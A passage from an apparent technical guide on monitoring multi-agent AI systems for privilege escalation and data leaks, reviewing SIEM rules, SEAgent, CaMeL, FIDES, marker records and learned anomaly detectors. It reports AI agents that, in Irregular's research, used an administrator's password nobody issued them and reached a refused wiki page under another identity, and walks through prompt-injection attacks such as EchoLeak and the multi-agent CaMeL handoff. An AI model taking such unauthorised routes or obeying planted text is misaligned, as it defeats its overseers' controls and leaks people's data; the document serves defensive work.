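Software can check a set of such permissions for contradictions and for rules that can never apply. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that software cannot decide whether a valid policy matches what the organisation intended, or what an agent may infer from the data it can still read. Someone in the customer data team has to judge whether letting Omar see "overdue: yes" is harmless.

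### Rules for suspicious sequences

The intersection rule examines one action at a time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a sequence of calls that are each authorised but whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope. To catch these sequences, a detector has to keep a record of what happened earlier in the task.

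Four sequences are worth a rule in almost any organisation, because each matches a known case and needs little knowledge of the task:

| Sequence | Known case | Likely harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal, then success on the same resource under another identity | Irregular's Analyst and the restricted wiki page | Somebody approved access in between |
| An agent uses a credential that nobody issued to it | Irregular's backup server agent and the administrator's password | The inventory is out of date |
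| An agent changes another agent's settings | Copilot and Claude Code in Rehberger's demonstration | A developer asked for the change |
| Two agents exchange a message for the first time | The ticket agents in AppOmni's demonstration | The company has just added an agent |

The first rule could look like this in a SIEM:

```
event 1: result=refused, resource=R, identity=X
event 2: result=allowed, resource=R, identity=Y, within 30 minutes
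alert if X and Y differ, both events share a trace number or a machine,
      and no log entry grants the access in between
```

The condition includes the machine because an agent that takes over an administrator's session may not pass on its trace number. In Irregular's wiki case, a rule that used only the trace number could have missed the second event.

The rule on credentials is probably the most reliable of the four, because the inventory already lists every credential an agent should use and the check is a simple comparison. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance indirectly supports several of these rules and adds that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. It gives no figures for how often alerts based on these measures would be false.

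Dana's leak would not trigger the first three rules. The fourth would also miss it, because the help agent and the report agent exchange messages every Friday. The fourth rule would catch the leak if the company kept a separate list of contacts for each kind of requester, since a support request had presumably never reached the report agent before.

Some systems block forbidden combinations of actions outright. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes the Agentic Principal Chain, which checks each request against the earlier actions in the session. A company could, for example, forbid a task that has read customer records from sending outside mail. The check takes at most 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of requests. In tests on AgentDojo, a collection of office tasks with planted attacks, however, blocking reduced the agents' usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

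### How SEAgent works

The intersection rule only compares actions with permissions, so it cannot detect an agent that exceeds its task while staying within everyone's permissions. Ji and colleagues cover this case by defining privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that fulfils the request. Their definition applies to every state in a round of work, from the request until no agent has another action to take.

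An agent can escalate its privileges with a single message. In Dana's case, the help agent did so at 10:42:09, when it asked for every overdue customer, 31 seconds before the mail went out.

SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues presented in January 2026, does not try to work out T_q. It approximates it with labels and rules about which flows of information are dangerous. Somebody first labels every tool, agent and document database:

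| Label | Applies to | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Tools | Local, external, physical |
| Action | Tools | Read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity | Tools | Low, moderate, high |
| Privacy | Tools, databases | General, personal |
| Integrity | Tools, agents, databases | Trusted, unfiltered |

These labels describe the parts of the system, unlike the data labels in the next section, which travel with the data.

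During each round, SEAgent builds a graph of how information has passed between agents and tools. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the route leading to it against a set of policies, starting with the most specific. The first match determines whether SEAgent blocks the call, allows it or asks the user. If no policy matches, the call goes ahead. One policy blocks any tool above low sensitivity if an unfiltered agent appears earlier on the route. Another blocks email if a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data appears earlier.

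The second of these would have stopped the mail in Dana's case, provided the company had labelled its customer lookup correctly. It would also stop the Friday list, which follows the same route from the lookup to the mail tool, so the company would have to add a policy that allows mail to the debt collectors' address. The earlier read of 4,000 records would still go ahead, because the agents are all trusted and no standard policy covers such a read. SEAgent also has no labels for people, so it cannot compare the read with Dana's entitlements.

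### What the 0% attack success rate covers

Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SEAgent on the InjecAgent and AgentDojo benchmarks. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.8% of the time against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence. On InjecAgent, attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent 7% to 80% of the time, depending on the type of attack.

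Both benchmarks test attacks that plant text in tool results or document databases. The only evidence on confused deputies is one case study, in which SEAgent blocked the smart-lock attack described earlier. The researchers also ran SEAgent on tasks with up to nine agents, but the tools in those tasks were simulated, so they turned off the labels and policies and measured only task success and cost. The 0% is therefore weak evidence about attacks that pass from one agent to another, and nobody has measured SEAgent's false alarms in that setting.

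SEAgent raised few false alarms with a single agent. On API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tasks, it flagged none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and two (5.1%) of those that needed three or more. In those two, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to save health data or book an appointment. IsolateGPT flagged up to 18% of tasks. A company's own tools could produce more false alarms, since many office tasks involve reading something from outside and then changing a record.

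The policy checks take a few thousandths of a second. The memory component clears the agents' context after each round and uses a language model to retrieve whatever the next request needs. It increased the time for single-tool tasks from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds and reduced the share of correct tool calls in two-tool tasks from 74% to 50%. On the longer tasks with several agents, though, it reduced the text the models had to process by more than 30%.

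The results also depend on three assumptions: that the tools come from a trusted source, that a lone agent is trustworthy, and that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to. The first assumption doesn't hold in the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, where the attacker took over a low-risk tool. If the company had labelled that tool as trusted, SEAgent's policies would not have treated its output as suspicious.

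The assumption about hostile input is harder to defend, as Irregular's research system showed. Ma and colleagues' test is further evidence against it, because nobody planted any text and the employee asked a proper question. SEAgent's standard policies would probably miss both cases. Every agent came from the company itself, so a careful administrator would have labelled them all as trusted. With no unfiltered source on the route, no policy would match, and SEAgent would allow the call by default. SEAgent defends against manipulation from outside, so a company that uses it still needs the intersection rule and the sequence rules.

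### Estimating what a request needs

Other researchers try to estimate T_q directly. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026), a language model writes a plan from the user's request and the list of available tools before the agent has read anything else, so planted text cannot influence the plan. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan. For example, if a user asks who is invited to an event, the plan contains calendar and contact lookups, so the code blocks an email that the agent tries to send because of instructions planted in the event's description.

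Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, tested this on recorded AgentDojo runs. Stricter plans stopped more attacks but also flagged more harmless tasks:

| What the code checks | Attacks that would still succeed | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – |
| Tools | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

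Most of the protection comes from checking that agents use only the tools listed in the plan. Checking the order of steps adds little security and many false alarms, because agents often do things in a different but harmless order. Even checking the list alone interrupts a lot of legitimate work, because about 15% of harmless tasks need a tool that the plan leaves out.

Shavit reduced the false alarms in two ways. First, the code stopped checking calls that only read the user's own data, on the reasoning that a read does no harm until the agent changes or sends something. With checks on tools and arguments, 4.3% of attacks would still reach their harmful step, and the share of harmless tasks flagged fell to 25.4%. Second, another language model reviewed the remaining alarms without seeing any tool results. It cleared a quarter of the harmless calls and none of the harmful ones, and each review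 took about 3.6 seconds. About one harmless task in five still raised an alarm, which is far too many for a security team to investigate. A company could ask the user to confirm the flagged step instead.

The attack figures come from recordings of a model from May 2024. When Shavit tried the same attack on a newer model without any defence, the attack failed in all 20 runs, so the plan had no successful attacks to prevent. The recordings also can't show what an agent does after it is blocked. Shavit assumes that it does not find another way, but Irregular's agents sometimes did.

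Veski and colleagues make a similar estimate with a small model that matches the request to a list of permissions. It picked exactly the right set for about 90% of requests, in under 20 milliseconds. But the model selects operations such as "read projects", so it can't distinguish reading 10 records for Dana from reading 4,000 for the attacker.

The arguments are the difficult part for plans too. Dana's request was to go through her open tickets, and nobody can list the customers concerned until an agent has read them. Shavit's plans left the arguments open in 61% of steps. Ji and colleagues exploited this kind of gap in CaMeL, another defence that fixes the plan in advance. In their example, a homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message, but an attacker had added a different ID to the message. The agent followed the plan exactly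 and gave the attacker access.

Skipping checks on reads is also risky in a company where people have different permissions. In Ma and colleagues' test, the leak consisted only of a read and an answer, and Shavit acknowledges that such a leak would get past his system. The intersection rule covers that case well. A plan is more useful for changes and outgoing messages, where Dana's colleagues may all have the same rights but only some tasks require using them.

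With several agents, it also matters whose request the plan comes from. Dana's request does not mention sending mail to anyone outside the company, so a plan based on it would have blocked the report agent's message. The company would have to make that plan once, at the start, and apply it to every agent under the same trace number. If the records agent made its own plan from the help agent's message, the task would be to find every overdue customer, and the attacker's instruction would pass the check.

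## Detecting unusual data movement

An agent can pass every check on its permissions and its plan and still send data somewhere it should not go, so security teams can also monitor the data itself. They can track how much moves and where it goes, label it with the people who may receive it, or plant false records and watch for them to turn up elsewhere. Each method misses attacks that another would catch.

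### How much data moves, and where it goes

Dana's leak would already stand out against a baseline for support clerks alone. The company can go further and keep a separate baseline for each combination of task type, source and destination:

| Task type | Source | Destination | Customer records per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support request | Customer database | Ticket system | Median 8, 99th percentile 40 |
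| Weekly overdue list | Customer database | Debt collection firm | About 4,000 |
| Support request | Customer database | Outside mailbox | No earlier case |

Half of all support requests need 8 records or fewer, and 99% need no more than 40. The leak involved 4,000 records and used a route that no support request had used before. Either fact would justify an alert. The weekly list is produced only 52 times a year, which is too few for a useful 99th percentile, but the company can compare each list with the largest one so far.

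The task type has to come from something that planted text can't change, such as the requester's department in the signed token. If the help agent described its own task, the attacker could use the ticket to make it write "weekly overdue list". The company should also count records where they leave the database, because a summary of 4,000 customers may fit in a small email. It can then use the trace number to link the database read to the email.

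A patient attacker can defeat this baseline. Suppose the attacker gets the agents to fetch 10 records in each of 400 tasks, spread over 20 working days. Every task is close to the median, and the extra 200 records a day disappear in a daily total that normally varies between 1,000 and 1,500. A detector that keeps relearning its baseline would even come to treat the extra records as normal. The company therefore also needs a running total for each destination:

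```
total(D) = number of different customers whose records an agent read,
           within the last 90 days, in tasks that then sent data to D
alert if total(D) > 50 and D is not an approved bulk recipient
```

This rule would fire at the sixth task, after 60 customers instead of 4,000. An attacker with 80 mailboxes could send data on 50 customers to each and stay within the limit, so the company should also keep a combined total for all new addresses. Neither total helps if the data goes to an approved bulk recipient whose mailbox the attacker has taken over.

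Baselines also work badly against an impostor who behaves like the real agent. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that detection models tuned to normal behaviour may miss a false identity until a confirmed anomaly turns up.

### The Salesloft Drift exports

In August 2025, attackers exported data in bulk from the Salesforce customer databases of many companies. They logged in with stolen tokens for the connections between these companies' Salesforce accounts and Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers did not exploit any flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The exports ran from August 8 to at least August 18, and Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

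ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities among the stolen data. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and keys to other cloud services, which could let them escalate their privileges further. They also deleted their query jobs to hide what they had done, but Malpedia, a reference site on malware and attackers, repeats Google's finding that this did not affect the logs. An affected company could therefore still discover the exports by checking its records of past queries.

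A baseline for the Drift connection might have raised an alert during those ten days, depending on what the connection normally did, because some integrations copy whole tables every night for good reasons. It would also have had to cover more than Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, first described the Salesforce exports on August 26. Two days later they added that the attackers had also compromised tokens for Drift Email, and they advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

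### EchoLeak and small leaks

A volume baseline would be of little use against EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Security discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Copilot is an assistant that can search an organisation's mail and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack in four steps:

1. An attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions for the assistant.
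2. Copilot retrieves the email and treats its text as instructions.
3. It looks up other data that the employee may read.
4. It encodes this data in a request to an outside address, where the attacker can read it.

The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Leaking one password or one paragraph of a contract would be enough to do damage, and would not noticeably change the daily total of data moved. Aim Security found the flaw through research, not through an alarm at a customer's company. Microsoft fixed it and reported no known use against customers, so the case does not show how well customers' monitoring would have worked.

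In ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, the request to the attacker's address came from the provider's servers. A company monitoring routes might therefore find no trace of it in the user's browser or its own endpoint records, and would need the provider's logs to see it.

EchoLeak involved one assistant that read a stranger's text, and the Drift attackers used the stolen tokens themselves, so neither was mainly a case of agents talking to agents. Dana's chain could leak data in the same ways, but these cases are not evidence of how often agents leak data by passing it to one another.

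### Labels that travel with the data

EchoLeak sent data to somebody who had no right to it. A detector can check for that, regardless of the amount of data, by using information-flow control. This method goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model of secure information flow. *SPA* (2026) summarises the approach as giving each value a security class and allowing information to flow only where the ordering of the classes permits it.

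A lattice is a set of labels with an order and a rule for combining any two of them. The most useful labels for this purpose are sets of permitted recipients. Anything made from several inputs may go only to recipients that all the inputs permit, so the combined label is the intersection of the sets:

```
salary table      {HR, Finance}
contract          {Finance, Legal}
budget forecast   {Finance}

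summary of all three = {HR, Finance} ∩ {Finance, Legal} ∩ {Finance}
                     = {Finance}
```

The label depends on what went into the summary, so the agent's wording doesn't affect it. This is the main advantage of labelling over DLP filters that look for known patterns.

Dana's company could start with a simple version that uses the traces it already keeps. It would label each main data source with its permitted recipients, intersect the labels of everything read under one trace number, and raise an alert if any actual recipient is missing from the result. Suppose a customer's record may go to support, finance and that customer, and an overdue customer's record may also go to the debt collectors. The Friday list passes, but Tuesday's mail fails because the attacker's address is not a permitted recipient for 4,000 other people's records. The slow version of the attack also fails,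 at the first task instead of the sixth.

The same check would have caught AppOmni's ServiceNow demonstration, in which an agent copied a confidential ticket into one that an ordinary user could read. To catch such copying, the company has to treat writing to a shared place as sending data to everyone who can read it.

Labels work poorly when a permitted recipient takes more data than it should. The Drift attackers presented valid tokens, so a label check would probably have treated them as Drift and allowed the exports. Assigning the labels is also difficult. For example, an email's sender and recipients give only a guess at who may read it, since the email may have been shared more widely.

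### Why long contexts flood the analyst

In an ordinary program, a developer can often trace which inputs affect which outputs. This is harder with a language model because it processes its whole context together. *GIF* (2026) points out that any token (a word or part of a word) may weakly affect any later one, so the only safe assumption is that everything the model has read affects everything it writes. Each output then carries the combined restrictions of all the labels in the context, and these can only become stricter as the agent reads more.

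This causes false alarms even in Dana's legitimate task. Suppose the company lets the help agent send replies directly to customers, and the agent reads all ten customers' records before writing the first reply. The first record is allowed to go to support, finance and customer A, and the second to support, finance and customer B. The intersection of these lists contains neither customer, so all ten replies trigger an alert, although each contains only the recipient's own data. With 125 such tasks a day and eight customers in each, an analyst would receive 1,000 alerts a day, none of them about a real leak.

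The problem gets worse if the agent keeps its context between tasks. After one payroll question that only HR may see, the agent can't answer support, because the intersection of {HR} and {Support} is empty. Security researchers call this label creep. Clearing the context after each task helps, but the agent then forgets things its users may want it to remember.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far a better arrangement of agents can reduce the problem. They generated more than 9,000 random tasks with 4 to 20 tool calls each, and measured what share of the calls introduced or ran under a sensitive label. Three findings are useful for a company with several agents:

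- **Direct connections help.** If all messages pass through a central agent, that agent picks up every label. With four sensitive calls out of 20, this layout put about 5 percentage points more of the calls under a sensitive label than direct connections did.
- **More agents help, but they cost more to monitor.** Each agent has its own context, which keeps labels apart. But 5 fully connected agents have 10 connections to watch, and 20 have 190.
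- **Grouping sensitive tools helps.** Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread in every layout.

Every exchange passes through Dana's help agent, so it is the worst place for labels to collect. Even the best layout left many harmless calls under a sensitive label. The simulation used no language model and had no way to relax a label, so its percentages would not apply to a real company. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot solve the problem and that systems need safe ways to remove labels.

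### How FIDES keeps data out of the context

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers. FIDES reduces label creep by limiting what the model reads. It gives each piece of data two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether its source is trusted. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to another tool.

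With FIDES, Dana's request could run like this:

1. The help agent opens ticket 5512. The text comes from an outsider, so FIDES stores it as `#ticket_5512` and the agent's model does not see it.
2. The agent asks a second, isolated model to choose the ticket's topic from a fixed list. This model reads the text but has no tools.
3. The agent learns that the topic is "billing" and fetches that customer's record.
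4. The isolated model drafts a reply from the ticket and the record, and Dana receives the draft.

The planted instructions might spoil the draft, but they cannot make the agent look up every overdue customer, because the model that chooses the tools never reads them. The fixed list also keeps instructions from reaching that model. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little for an instruction, so a company can decide to trust it more than free text.

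FIDES checks before each consequential action that the decision to act came from a trusted context. It also checks, before data goes out, that every recipient is allowed to read it. The second check alone would not prevent prompt injection but would limit what an attacker could obtain.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o. An unprotected agent fell for 152 attacks. With the checks switched on, no attack succeeded, but this was also true of an ordinary agent with the same checks. What FIDES adds is that more of the legitimate work gets done:

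| Harmless tasks completed | No checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger model. It did worse on travel tasks because most of those tools were allowed to run in an untrusted context, so the variables hindered the agent without helping. FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than an agent with no checks. In banking, many tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks forbid.

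In the test, FIDES created variables only when data was untrusted, never because its readers were restricted, so the results don't show how well hiding data would prevent the false alarms about Dana's ten replies. The researchers also marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, but a real company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose. FIDES controls only direct flows, so someone who can observe which tools an agent calls may still learn something from the sequence, such as whether a customer is in debt.

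### CaMeL and the handoff between agents

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, goes further and has the model write the whole plan before it reads any outside data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its two parts as a pair of separated models, against attacks on the plan, and labels called capabilities, against attacks on the data. For one of Dana's tickets, the first model might write this program:

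```
ticket = read_ticket(5512)
record = read_customer(ticket.customer_number)
reply  = isolated_model("Draft a reply", ticket, record)
send_reply(ticket.sender, reply)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records what each value depends on. The reply depends on the ticket and one customer's record, so the other nine customers' labels do not affect it. That removes the false alarms from the earlier example. The program also contains no line that fetches all overdue customers, and text in the ticket cannot add one.

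The ticket can still influence the values, as in the front-door example. An attacker could write another customer's number in the ticket, and the program would fetch that customer's record. The labels would catch the leak at the program's last line, because the sender is not allowed to receive that record. CaMeL therefore needs both the fixed plan and a policy on where data may go.

CaMeL's designers intended it for a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents using it work together. They asked a lead agent to send a colleague called Julie a summary of all job applicants over Slack. A database agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction, and the lead agent put the summary into its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request,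 so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Each agent had followed its own plan correctly, but the text had lost its untrusted label when it passed from one agent to the next.

The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The instruction may not contain anything that came from a tool, and the variables keep their labels when they reach the receiving agent. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The tests used no policies on where data may go, so they show that planted text could not add steps to a plan, but not that the system would notice a leak within a permitted plan.

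Any company that labels data should take the same precaution. If the help agent pastes customer records into an ordinary message to the report agent, the report agent can't determine who the data is meant for.

### What this tracking costs

Most figures on CaMeL's drawbacks come from researchers with rival defences, and the figures vary widely. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that for the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL needed 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as an unprotected agent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the rival system completed 59.

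Peters-Gill and colleagues offer some hope that better models will reduce this drawback. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. Part of the difficulty is that the model must write code to handle a tool's results before seeing any, so the company has to document the exact format of every tool's output.

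*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises using Python for the plans, because some of the language's features make programs hard to verify in advance. *CaMeLoT* works on that problem with temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events.

### What happens after a block

FIDES and CaMeL were designed to stop forbidden actions. A security team that wants only alerts can run the same checks without blocking, but an analyst then has to review every false alarm. Several systems from 2026 therefore look for ways to finish legitimate work without breaking a rule.

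*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, which builds on FIDES and lets the agent consider the policies when it plans. Prudentia completed more tasks and needed less human approval than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without showing them to the agent.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent create a temporary copy of itself to read an untrusted page. The copy starts with the agent's current label and returns only a short form containing, for example, a ticket number and a severity from a fixed list. The system then discards the copy, and the original agent's label can stay the same. A manipulated copy could still choose the wrong severity, and even a short form can reveal something confidential, so the company has to decide which fields to trust and who may receive them.

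APPA checks the label that an action would produce as well as the agent's current label. This matters for tools that read and send data in one step. If a tool fetches a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside address, checking only the agent's label before the call would not reveal the problem, and by the time the label could be checked again, the email would have been sent.

In tests on 20 invented office workflows, APPA completed between 176 and 180 of 200 runs with each of three models, and no attack succeeded. Two FIDES setups completed 36% to 46% of the runs and let 26% to 35% of the attacks through. These results are weak evidence about FIDES as a design, because Kravchenko and colleagues configured it themselves and its policies lacked some of the rules that the workflows tested, such as exact recipients. The comparison between APPA with and without its temporary copies is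 more convincing. Without them, one model's completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5% but attacks still failed, so the copies help agents finish their work and the security comes from the checks.

### Planted marker records

Dana's company could also add 20 invented customers to its database of 40,000. These marker records look real, but they have no tickets or orders, so no support request should ever need one. Each has its own email address, which the company controls. The company can then watch for a marker in three places:

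| Where the marker appears | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| In a database read | Someone or something fetched a record that no support task needs | Whether the data went anywhere |
| In an outgoing message | Data from the database reached that exit | Who caused it, and how much else left |
| As mail to the invented customer's address | Somebody outside has the record | When and by which route it left |

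False alarms should be rare as long as the company accounts for its bulk jobs. If two of the 20 markers have overdue balances, the Friday list would include both, and the debt collectors would chase people who don't exist. The company should remove the markers before the list goes out and treat reads of them as normal when finance makes the request. A support request that fetches them would still be suspicious.

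The absence of a hit is much weaker evidence. An attacker who takes 4,000 records at random has an 88% chance of fetching at least one of the 20 markers, but one who takes 10 records has only a 0.5% chance. Markers are therefore useful for detecting bulk copying but almost useless for detecting a small leak like EchoLeak.

A lack of marker alerts is even less informative when agents summarise records. On the Tuesday of the leak, the records agent would certainly have fetched both overdue markers, because the attacker asked for every overdue customer. But if the report agent's summary named only 50 of the 4,000, chosen without regard to the markers, it would have about a 2.5% chance of naming either marker. A summary that gave only totals would name neither. The mail gateway would then find no marker in a message based on all 4,000 records, so the company should watch for markers at the database,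 before any agent can reword them.

False passwords and keys are more likely than false customer records to stay intact when agents handle data, because a credential works only if it is copied exactly. The Drift attackers searched the stolen records for cloud keys. A false key in an old support case would not have revealed the export, but it could have raised an alarm when they tried to use it. A false administrator password in a maintenance script could similarly have exposed Irregular's backup server agent. The alarm would show that somebody had tried the password, but not whether it was an intruder or one of the company's own agents trying to finish a task.

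## Learned anomaly detectors, false alarms and testing

A fixed rule catches only the sequences its author thought of, and a false password raises an alarm only if somebody tries it. Learned anomaly detectors are meant to catch what these miss. They learn from examples what normal exchanges between agents or attacks look like, then score new exchanges. Researchers have published several since early 2025, mostly with impressive results. Whether a company could use them depends largely on how often they raise false alarms, which the published tests hardly measure.

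### How a detector computes a score

These detectors treat a group of agents as a graph, in which each agent is a node and each message is an edge between two nodes. Some also add nodes for tools. On the day of the leak, the graph for Dana's company had three agent nodes, with edges from the help agent to the records agent and back, and from the help agent to the report agent.

Most detectors compare messages by converting each one into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The detector can score how similar two embeddings are with a single number, which is 1 when the embeddings, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

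*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores agents with a graph neural network. Each layer of the network updates an agent's numbers using the messages it received and the numbers of the agents that sent them. After two layers, an agent's numbers also reflect the messages its senders received. The network then turns these numbers into a probability that the agent is compromised. The researchers trained it on conversations in which they had labelled the attackers.

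Companies rarely have labelled attacks. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore train only on normal conversations and create artificial anomalies by adding random noise to some of the embeddings. The score itself is simple:

```
score(agent) = -(average similarity between this agent and the others)
```

Suppose four agents answer the same question. Three of the answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the fourth has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. The first three agents each score -(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = -0.7, and the fourth scores -0.3, the highest and therefore most suspicious score.

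*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, which measures how far each agent strays from the theme of the conversation. It checks both whole messages and single words, because an attack may take up only a few words of a long message. It can also highlight the words that raised the score, such as "find the personal details", although it sometimes highlights punctuation.

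A detector can also score a message before anyone receives it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, add the message to a simulation of the group and estimate how its effects would spread. A second network, trained only on harmless traffic, then tries to reconstruct the result. It reconstructs familiar situations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of its error serves as the score. SAIGuard holds back a message if the error exceeds this threshold:

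```
threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD
```

The median is calculated from the errors on harmless traffic, and MAD is the median distance of those errors from it. Multiplying MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. With a median of 0.20 and a MAD of 0.02, the threshold would be 0.289.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also examines whole paths through the graph. It compares the sequence of agents and tools with a library of attack paths, which a language model drafts and security experts correct. The path alone is often not enough to identify an attack. In one example, an attacker's email makes an assistant look up the user's calendar and send out private details, and a legitimate reply about a meeting follows the same path. The system therefore also uses language models to judge the agents' behaviour and the content of their messages.

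### What the five detectors achieved

The four detectors that use graph neural networks share much of their test setup. Typically, eight agents exchange several rounds of messages, and the researchers compromise three of them. In most tests, the agents discuss quiz questions, school mathematics or questions about documents, and the compromised agents push a wrong answer. The tests also include InjecAgent, where some of the planted text contains instructions to steal data.

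The researchers mainly report the attack success rate and the AUC (area under the curve). The attack success rate is roughly the share of agents or tasks for which the attacker gets the intended result. The AUC describes how well a detector separates compromised agents from normal ones, where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

| Detector | Learns from | Agents in tests | Main results | False-positive rate |
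|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, February 2025 | Labelled attacks | 8, then 20 to 80 | With 65 agents, attack success fell from 51% to 12% | Not among the main results |
| SentinelAgent, May 2025 | No training of its own; language models judge | 3 and 4 | Detected three staged attacks | Not reported |
| BlindGuard, August 2025 | Normal conversations | 8, then 20 and 50 | AUC of 60% to 94% | Not reported |
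| XG-Guard, December 2025 | Normal conversations | 8 | AUC of 87% to 99.6% | Not reported |
| SAIGuard, June 2026 | Normal conversations | 8, then 20 to 80 | Average attack success fell from 35% to 5% | Not reported |

Training a detector on labelled attacks helps as long as later attacks resemble them. In Miao and colleagues' tests, G-Safeguard's AUC was at least 94% on every kind of attack it had trained on. When they trained it on prompt injection and tested it on false memories, its AUC fell to 60–64%, while BlindGuard's was 73–79%. The second test is more relevant to a company that doesn't know how it will be attacked.

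BlindGuard's AUC also stayed between 76% and 84% when attackers tried a simple way to evade it, imitating the reasoning behind the correct answer while arguing for the wrong one. A determined attacker who could test messages against the detector might do better.

Removing suspicious agents from the conversation does not always help. In Wang and colleagues' tests of G-Safeguard with the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four arrangements of the agents. When the agents formed a chain, for example, the attack success rate was 29% with G-Safeguard and 21% without it.

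Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Four teams tested G-Safeguard against false memories with agents in a chain, using the same model and the same source of attacks. With G-Safeguard on, attacks succeeded 10% of the time in Wang and colleagues' test, 4% in two later tests, and 35% in Shi and colleagues' test. Without any defence, the rates ranged from 18% to 40%, so the teams probably configured or scored the attack differently. Such large differences make it unwise to choose a detector from the published rankings.

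### What the tests reveal about false alarms

The tests of BlindGuard and XG-Guard mostly don't measure false alarms. Each test has three compromised agents, and the detector always flags the three agents with the highest scores. It would still flag three in a group with no attacker, and at Dana's company, which has only three agents, it would flag all of them on every task.

Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which a company would need because it wouldn't know how many attackers there are. In most cases, attacks succeeded about as often as before, but the researchers don't report how many innocent agents the detector flagged.

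If the researchers calculated the AUC from the three flags, as Miao and colleagues' description suggests, we can use it to estimate the share of innocent agents flagged under the three-agent rule. Every attacker the detector misses then means that it flags one innocent agent. On this assumption, XG-Guard's lowest AUC of 87% corresponds to flagging about 10% of the innocent agents, and its highest to about 0.3%. Pan and colleagues write that the AUC exceeds 90% in every setting, but their results include two values below 90%.

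Shi and colleagues report that, on one set of attacks, SAIGuard caught 99% of the hazardous messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were hazardous (its precision). If three messages in eight were hazardous, which would match the standard setup, the false-positive rate was about 1%. The threshold formula suggests a similar rate. If the scores on harmless traffic followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of them would exceed the threshold. SAIGuard checks nine scores against it (one for each of eight agents and one for the whole group), so up to 1.2% of harmless messages could trigger an alarm.

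### No test in a real organisation

None of the five detectors has published results from a real organisation's agents. Wang and colleagues' section on real-world application covers only role-playing agents that answer quiz questions. Shi and colleagues generated their conversations artificially, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only in simulated environments.

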